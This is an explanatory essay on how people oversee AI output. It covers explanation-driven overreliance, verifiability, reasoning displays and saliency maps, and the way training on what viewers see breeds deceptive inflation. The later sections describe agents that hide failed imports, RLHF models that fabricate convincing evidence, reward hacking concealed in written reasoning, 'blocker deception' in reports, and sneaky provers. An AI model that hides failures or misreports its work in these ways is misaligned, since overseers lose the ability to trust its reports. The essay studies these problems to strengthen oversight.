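| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations lowered both rejection rates, so they mainly made people more accepting. When the AI was wrong, explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Sources on their own helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people opened a link only about 28% of the time.

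People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half.

Expertise offers limited protection. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI that included explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased advice might have lowered their accuracy just as much without the explanations. *VArify* (2026) cites an experiment in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, could trust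 wrong answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking picture.

Making people think harder, for example by requiring them to answer before they see the AI's answer, isn't a complete remedy either. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such interventions have reduced overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. They seem to make people warier, like the overseer who was more suspicious than the careful one but had no higher d′.

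### Reasons that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than searching for a route.

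The drawing can show that a route exists, but not that there is none. If the drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may work. The manager would have the same difficulty with a timetable. If the AI says that a new patient can come on Thursday at three, the manager can check by glancing at the calendar, but if it says that no rearrangement of the week could make room for the patient, there may be no quick way to check.

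A small change to the question can also make a drawing useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but the person would have to trust that each route was the shortest. In a maze with loops, an AI could make the nearest exit look like the farthest by drawing a long detour to it.

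The same kind of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader needs to read only that sentence to check the claim. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may call the film terrible elsewhere.

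Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where the explanations did, the team of person and AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. It did in the remaining three, which include both of Bansal's, but also when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, so hindsight may have improved the fit.

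Reasons for an answer are different from accounts of how the AI reached it. Suppose an AI tells a clinic manager that the clinic has charged a patient twice. It could show two invoices for the same appointment, and the manager could compare them. It could instead report that the patient's payment history had the most influence on its conclusion. Even if that report is accurate, the manager can't tell from it whether the clinic charged the patient twice.

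Researchers usually call an explanation "faithful" if it matches how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The two invoices would settle the question even if the AI had guessed first and looked for evidence afterwards. This is fortunate, because the steps a language model writes out are not always the ones that determined its answer, and training can increase the mismatch.

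*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) objects that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, because it may be correlated with whether the answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, contradictions appeared in three of the explanations for wrong answers and in none for right ones. A contradiction alone doesn't prove which statement is false, but anyone who treated it as a warning would have made better decisions.

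### When checking is worth the effort

Even when an explanation makes checking possible, people may not bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice between solving the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and simply accepting it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, and higher stakes should reduce it too.

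They tested this with 731 people in five experiments on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the right one with an AI's help. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%, and when it was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The table compares overreliance under pairs of conditions. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers under the condition named first.

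| Maze | Conditions compared | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 by 10 | No route, drawn route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 25 by 25 | No route, drawn route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 50 by 50 | No route, drawn route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 25 by 25 | Route in words, drawn route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 50 by 50 | Route in words, drawn route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50 by 50 | Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

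These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, apparently on a log-odds scale. If so, 1.74 is the difference between accepting 50% of wrong answers and accepting 15%.

The drawn route clearly helped only in the largest mazes. In the smallest, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the drawing saved them little effort. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, but didn't find a clear one.

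A route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no route, even though it contained the same information as the drawn line. Larkin and Simon call such representations informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. When participants could trade part of their reward for an explanation, they also gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for one in words.

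In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer when the error is obvious enough. But software that can detect an illegal crossing could reject the answer without asking anyone.

The mazes also made the overseer's task unusually easy, because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error. But an AI that gives the manager bad advice can support it with reasons that are all true.

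Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show how much the task matters. They ran experiments on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which people pick the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one puzzle experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. In another experiment, with 100 people, neither written explanations nor heatmaps were reliably better than the AI's answer alone.

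Explanations helped a great deal on the LSAT questions. Eighty people each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the correct one.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
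| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people were more accurate than the AI's own 60%, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The paper reports the same test statistic for the correction rate and for accuracy, so one is probably a misprint, though the averages are consistent with each other.

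This result contradicts Bansal's and complicates Fok and Weld's thesis. Fok and Weld had classed the explanations in Bansal's LSAT task as not allowing verification, though an LSAT argument seems like something a reader could check step by step. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal's study, and ChatGPT-5's explanations worked much better than those. Whether an explanation makes an answer checkable evidently depends on how it is written as well as on the task. If the only way to tell whether an explanation allows verification is to see whether people's decisions improve, the thesis is close to circular.

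### Reasoning as text, code or a graph

When an AI solves a problem in steps, the way it displays them could affect how easily people find a mistake. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 university students and grade-school maths problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one of four displays:

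- ordinary text
- highlighted steps, shown one at a time
- pseudo-code, which looks like a simple program, with the value of each variable
- a graph, with quantities as boxes and calculations as the arrows between them

The three interactive displays also showed a summary of the problem and gave each variable its own colour. Students who judged a solution wrong had to say which step was wrong.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
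| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average score with any display. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study gives little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones.

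Identifying the faulty step is better evidence. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so a student who guessed would have found the right one at most a quarter of the time. Students found it 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with text, a difference that is hard to explain by suspicion alone. All three interactive displays did better than text, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The graph's colours and summary may have helped as much as its boxes and arrows.

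Another problem is that the paper gives the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two are probably errors. Separate comparisons of each interactive display with text still support the benefit for verdicts and faulty steps, but not for speed. The participants could all have solved these problems themselves, so the study shows that a good display helps competent people but leaves open whether it would help someone like the manager.

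A later experiment found that more structure can make things worse. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats. These are the results for three of them:

| Format | Preferred by | False alarm rate | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
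| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. However, each person checked each format only once, and the reasoning was sound in only some of those checks. False alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five false alarms in 26 judgments, a difference of three.

The two studies also differ because Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in four ways, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt to generate the reasoning for each format, so its wording and length varied too. A graph of a short solution may help readers, while a long plan before the solution may hinder them.

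A missing step is hard to see in any display of reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one example of an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and say whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They reported an error in 69.0% of the examples with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with an omission. The rate for sound examples was 15.5%. Some people may not have counted a missing step as a factual or logical error, but the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study also had trouble spotting omissions. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

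People also reported fewer errors when the reasoning included confident phrases such as "without doubt", although they didn't trust it more or agree with it more often. An AI could make flaws in its reasoning harder to find by rewriting it to sound decisive, without changing any of the steps.

Software can also look for the errors itself. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe ReasonDiag, a tool for reasoning that runs to dozens of steps or more. It works like this:

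1. An AI model labels each sentence by its role, such as making a plan or doing a calculation, and picks out the ones that can be checked.
2. The model links each of these sentences to the earlier ones it depends on.
3. The tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims.
4. It translates logical steps into formulas, and a conventional program called a solver tests whether each one follows from its premises.
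5. It draws the reasoning as a diagram, marks the suspicious steps and shows which later steps depend on them.

In one example, an AI has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It subtracts 1992 from 2025, which follows logically from its premise that the telescope was launched in 1992, but the actual launch year was 1990. A user could follow the diagram from the wrong result back to the wrong date.

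ReasonDiag also marks a claim as an error when its sources conflict or when it finds no sources, so that it misses as few errors as possible. This causes more false alarms, which users have to sort out from the evidence. In interviews, 16 people said the tool helped them locate errors and their causes. That is encouraging, but the interviews didn't measure a detection rate, and users could come to treat every unmarked step as correct.

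### Pictures of what a model responds to

Sometimes the overseer has to judge an AI system rather than one of its answers. Suppose the clinic is considering an AI that detects fractures in X-rays. It might get most test images right by recognising a label that one hospital prints in the corner, then fail on images from other hospitals. How the AI reaches its answers matters here, and Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be more useful for this kind of audit than for single decisions.

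A common tool for this is a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts most influenced the model. If the map for a fracture highlights the corner of the image instead of the bone, something is wrong. But people have trouble using such maps to judge individual answers. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues introduced HIVE, a method for testing visual explanations on people. They found that the explanations made people trust a model's predictions, even wrong ones, and didn't help them tell which were right.

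The maps themselves can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, and separately trained a network on images with random labels. Maps that show what a network has learned should change completely, but with some methods they barely changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a picture of a handwritten zero, several methods produced sensible-looking maps from a network that could do no better than guess.

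Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, a simple technique that traces the outlines in an image and needs no trained model. An outline of the zero looks like a good explanation to people because they would recognise the digit by its outline.

Later researchers have questioned these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes an argument that the results depend on the images used. Some methods that had failed the original test passed a revised version that combined several objects in one image. Failing the original test may therefore not be a reason to discard a method, but a map's plausible appearance is still weak evidence that the map is right.

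A more practical test is to give a model a known flaw and see whether the maps reveal it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this by training a model on images with a marker in one corner. The model was right 98% of the time when the marker was present and 63% when it was absent. On marked images, the hottest point was in that corner 96% of the time for a basic saliency map and every time for a method called Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, it was in that corner 56% of the time for the basic map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

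Grad-CAM thus exposed the habit even when the corner was empty, and a manager who saw that corner light up would have good reason to ask why. However, a program measured where the hottest point was, and the testers knew which corner to watch. Real bad habits are often harder to locate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heatmaps can't easily separate features that overlap, such as the texture of a background and a tint across the whole image. If the fracture detector relied on the tint of one hospital's scanner, the tint would cover the bone too, so a heatmap that lit up the bone would look right.

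## Partial views and AI trained to look right

If two situations look the same in any rendering, nobody can tell them apart by looking at it, as with the heatmap that can't separate bone from tint.

Suppose the clinic manager asks an AI agent to move 2,000 appointments from the old calendar into the new booking system. In situation s₁, all 2,000 arrive. In situation s₂, the agent's script fails on 60 of them and throws away the error messages. Either way, the screen reads "Import complete". If O(s) stands for what the overseer sees in situation s, the problem is that

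O(s₁) = O(s₂).

A manager who judges only by the screen is as likely to reject the sound import as the flawed one, whether they accept both, reject both or toss a coin. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are therefore equal for this pair of situations, so d′ is exactly 0. Looking for longer or knowing more about computer science wouldn't change that. The manager may know from experience that this agent loses records, but that is a reason to distrust every "Import complete" message, including the accurate ones.

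### When the screen decides the reward

Blind spots matter more if training rewards an AI for what a viewer sees, because training then removes mainly the visible flaws. Suppose an AI's work contains 100 flaws, of which 80 would leave a mark on the screen (the figures are invented). If training removes nine in ten of the visible flaws and none of the invisible ones, 8 visible and 20 invisible flaws remain. The work is much better, with 28 flaws instead of 100. But *a*, the chance that a flaw leaves a mark, has fallen from 80% to 29%, so checking the screen is now a much less effective way to find the remaining flaws.

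Training can also favour an AI that hides flaws people would otherwise see. Suppose two agents do imports like the clinic's. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time and shows an error message when it fails. Agent B succeeds 70% of the time but always leaves a clean screen. Viewers have learned that a clean screen usually means success, so they give it a 95% chance of success, and they give no credit for an error message.

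| | Agent A shows its failures | Agent B hides its failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs that succeed | 80% | 70% |
| Jobs that end with a clean screen | 80% | 100% |
| Average credit from viewers | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.95 |

B does worse work and earns 25% more credit. If training rewards this credit, it will make agents more like B.

Making viewers more suspicious doesn't solve the problem by itself. If they give a clean screen only 60% credit, A earns 0.48 and B earns 0.60, which is still 25% more. Suspicion becomes useful once real successes produce evidence that a hidden failure can't, such as a correct list of all the appointments in the new system. Viewers can then give full credit for the list, and A earns more than B as long as they give a clean screen without the list less than a third of full credit.

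### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which produced the simulated robot's backflip and which companies now use to train chatbots. G(s) is the true value of what happened, s. The viewer sees only O(s) and averages the value over the things that might have happened. This average, G_obs(s), is the value as it looks to the viewer.

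Standard RLHF assumes that viewers see everything. If they don't, then even with unlimited feedback it trains the AI to maximise G_obs instead of G. The viewer can err in either direction:

overestimate: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimate: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference agent, such as the one that actually performs best.

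- *Deceptive inflation*: viewers overestimate the agent more than the reference on average, and the agent looks better than the reference.
- *Overjustification*: viewers underestimate the agent less than the reference on average, but the agent really does worse.

If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, viewers overestimate each of B's failures by 0.95. Failures make up 30% of B's jobs, so the average overestimate is 0.285, compared with 0 for A. B also looks better than A, so it meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to A. Strictly by the definition, B also overjustifies slightly, because viewers underestimate every real success by 0.05 and B has fewer successes than A.

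Lang and colleagues give a better example of overjustification. A PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but the research suffers because the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same rendering. Take an agent that looks as good as possible but isn't one of the best, and one of the best agents that doesn't look as good as possible. Compared with the truly best agent, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one equation:

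average G_obs − average G = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The left side is larger for the best-looking agent, because that agent looks better and does worse. The right side must therefore be larger too, so either its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. Because the agent looks better, a higher E⁺ counts as deceptive inflation, and because it does worse, a lower E⁻ counts as overjustification. The proof doesn't require the agent to have any intent, since training may have favoured scripts that throw away errors.

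Two simulations show how the viewer's assumptions affect what the agent learns. In one, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The viewer sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the viewer can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A viewer who thinks a hidden error is unlikely ends up training the agent to hide errors.

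In the other simulation, the agent installs a mathematics library, and by default a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log that the viewer would rather not read. If the viewer is too suspicious when the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent learns to produce the long log every time. In both simulations, the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

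The simulated viewers are formulas, though, whose beliefs about a screen don't depend on which agent produced it. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between looking good and doing well would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves. Such a viewer would credit A's clean screens at 100% and B's at 70%, so A would earn 0.80 and B 0.70. This is a reason to keep a record of how each agent's work turned out, but training keeps changing an agent's behavior, so the record can soon be out of date.

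Training could also account for what the viewer can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. Using the method requires knowing what the viewer would believe on seeing each possible screen, which varies from person to person.

Even perfect knowledge of the viewer's beliefs may not be enough to work out what they want. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the viewer's feedback can't show how much they would mind the suppression. The method may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that they like it.

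### People approve more wrong answers after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They gave two tasks to small language models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python code to solve a problem.

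The reading task had two versions of the reward. One came from a model trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

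The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. This table gives their detection rates, counting "unsure" as a rejection, for questions that the model got wrong both times:

| Task | Source of the reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
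| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Judgements of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, evaluators picked the wrong one of the two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Evaluators weren't being lazy, since they spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

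Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Training removed most of the contradictions but not the wrong answers. The trained model also made up more convincing evidence, including statistics.

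The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and they were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluators thought of. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its simple structure made the error easy to find.

The programming result is somewhat predictable, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests and it learned to pass them. They also found that people's own checks were similar enough to those tests for the same programs to fool them. The programming study had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). The reading results are stronger (p = 0.003 for both rewards).

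The researchers also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Those models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. Today's models are much larger and make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the clinic manager would also be less able to evaluate their work than the people in the study were.

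### When reasoning and reports leave things out

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers or other AI models read this reasoning to catch *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut without doing the task. For example, an agent might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The written reasoning is a rendering of how the model works, and it too can stop being informative if training rewards how it looks.

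Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally affecting the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
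| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would have been about 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have concluded that openly discussed shortcuts were disappearing and the problem was going away.

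In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the difference, although this is only one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The clinic manager is more likely to read an agent's final report than its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, says the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". If the agent can't find the file with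 March's appointments and doesn't mention it, the manager gets the same positive report as after a complete import.

This finding doesn't show that the models learned the omissions because people preferred clean reports. OpenAI also advertises that the new models use fewer words, and a model that learns to be brief may leave out a sentence the reader needs. Whatever the cause, extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The manager could similarly try asking the agent to list everything it couldn't do.

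### What the model knows and what a viewer would believe

Asking the AI works only if it answers truthfully, and it is hard to train an AI to be truthful about things its trainers can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault. An AI controls the vault to protect a diamond, and people watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out a series whose predicted footage looks good. Some footage looks good only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI presumably needs to represent the tampering internally.

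Suppose the developers train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" It could learn to answer from its own information, or to give the answer that a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Truthful answer | Answer a viewer would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody entered the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
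| A thief took the diamond and put a photo of it in front of the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

An AI that imitates viewers and a truthful one give the same answers whenever viewers can see what happened. They differ only when the footage is misleading, and then the people who mark the answers are wrong too. If 5 of 1,000 training examples involve a photo that nobody notices, the imitator gets full marks and the truthful AI gets 995. Removing every doubtful example would at best make their scores equal. The developers are like someone choosing between two programs that agree on every available test. They need an input on which the two AIs differ, but they can't tell which answer to it is right.

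Favouring the simpler way of answering might help if telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues object that it may not be. An AI could represent the world in terms very different from ours, and translating those terms into an honest answer might be more complicated than predicting what a viewer would say.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small program that uses this activity to estimate whether the model's output is wrong. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, the probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the model they had trained themselves, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a small model's internal activity often contains no information about whether its program is wrong.

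### More views and occasional full inspections

The most obvious reply is to show the overseer more. If N(s) is a second view, such as a count of the appointments in the new system, then the overseer can't tell two situations apart only if

O(s₁) = O(s₂) and N(s₁) = N(s₂).

A second view can therefore only reduce the number of situations that look alike. The count would expose the 60 missing appointments, just as a side camera would have exposed the robot's fake grasp. But the count wouldn't reveal 60 appointments that arrived with the wrong time. If training rewards a screen that looks right and a correct count, it still won't penalise wrong times.

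A developer can leave the second view out of the reward and use it only for checking. If the screen keeps improving during training while the hidden count gets worse, the agent is learning to look good. This check stops working if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the two agree, because the hidden count then influences the outcome much as a reward does.

Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap, partial checks with a few expensive, complete ones. Suppose a programmer fully inspects a randomly chosen share *q* of the jobs by agents A and B, and an inspected job earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average rewards are then

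A: 0.76(1 − q) + 0.80q

B: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.70q

A overtakes B only if the programmer inspects about two thirds of the jobs. But if B loses 10 points for every hidden failure that the programmer finds, inspecting about 6% of them is enough, and the manager might be able to pay for that. The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which jobs the programmer will inspect and that the inspection finds every hidden failure. A programmer who reads only the agent's log, for instance, also has a partial view and could miss some failures.

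### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning follows the same idea as the hidden count, but such a policy is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

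The exposure means that outsiders can't assume a company has kept the reasoning out of the reward, even when the company intends to. The exposure doesn't prove that the reward changed what the models wrote.

A model's reasoning can also become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to hack their rewards. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the model learned to hack while writing as if it were really solving the problem. This may be because the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty would have discouraged doing so openly.

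### Training an AI to be easy to check

Instead of protecting a rendering from the reward, developers can reward the AI for work that a checker can judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with grade-school maths problems. They call a solution *legible* if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions less legible, so they used a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier:

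1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again with the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the game repeats.

The sneaky prover is meant to expose errors that the verifier misses, so that the next verifier will catch them. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems correctly.

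The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The benefit of the helpful prover's training carried over to people even though only a small model had served as the checker. If that holds for other tasks, developers could make outputs easier to check without paying people to judge thousands of them.

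The decline fits Wen and colleagues' results, although Kirchner and colleagues deliberately trained their sneaky prover to mislead. A wrong solution from the sneaky prover may look as clear as a right one from the helpful prover, so an overseer can't judge a solution by its clarity alone and needs to know how the developers trained the model.

The helpful prover's reward also depends on whether the solution is correct, which the developers have to find out without relying on the verifier. This is easy for grade-school maths, where every problem has a known answer, but the clinic's booking system has no answer key. Developers could train a model on programs that come with thorough tests and hope that it also writes clearer code for the clinic, but the manager still couldn't read that code. To help the manager directly, the game would need a verifier given only what the manager sees, such as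 the booking page and a list of imported appointments. The helpful prover would be rewarded for correct imports that this verifier could recognise as correct from those screens, while a sneaky prover would try to produce the same screens from faulty imports.

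## Measuring whether overseers catch flaws

An experiment can test whether any rendering lets an overseer catch flaws. To find out whether the manager can recognise a faulty import from the booking page and a list of imported appointments, a programmer prepares some sound imports and some with planted flaws, and the manager judges them without knowing which are which.

### A test with planted flaws

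A fair test takes about five steps:

1. An expert collects outputs and confirms that they are sound.
2. The expert plants one flaw in some of them and writes down what it is.
3. A computer shuffles the outputs, so that neither the overseers nor the person running the session knows which ones have flaws.
4. Chance decides which overseers get the rendering. The others get whatever they would normally rely on, such as the AI's own summary.
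5. Each overseer accepts or rejects each output and explains every rejection, while the computer records the time.

No overseer should see both the sound and the flawed version of an output, because comparing them would reveal the flaw. The test also needs plenty of sound outputs to measure false alarms. Zhou and colleagues' reasoning study gave little evidence about these because nine of every ten solutions in it were wrong.

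Suppose each group judges 60 flawed outputs and 60 sound ones, with these invented results:

| Group | Outputs | Rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the rendering | Flawed | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| Without it | Flawed | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| With the rendering | Sound | 6 of 60 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Without it | Sound | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |

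The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For a rate *p* measured on *n* outputs, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The rendering looks better on both measures, but the interval for the 15-percentage-point gain in detection rate runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Each group would have to judge about 150 flawed outputs to give an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement from 60% to 75%.

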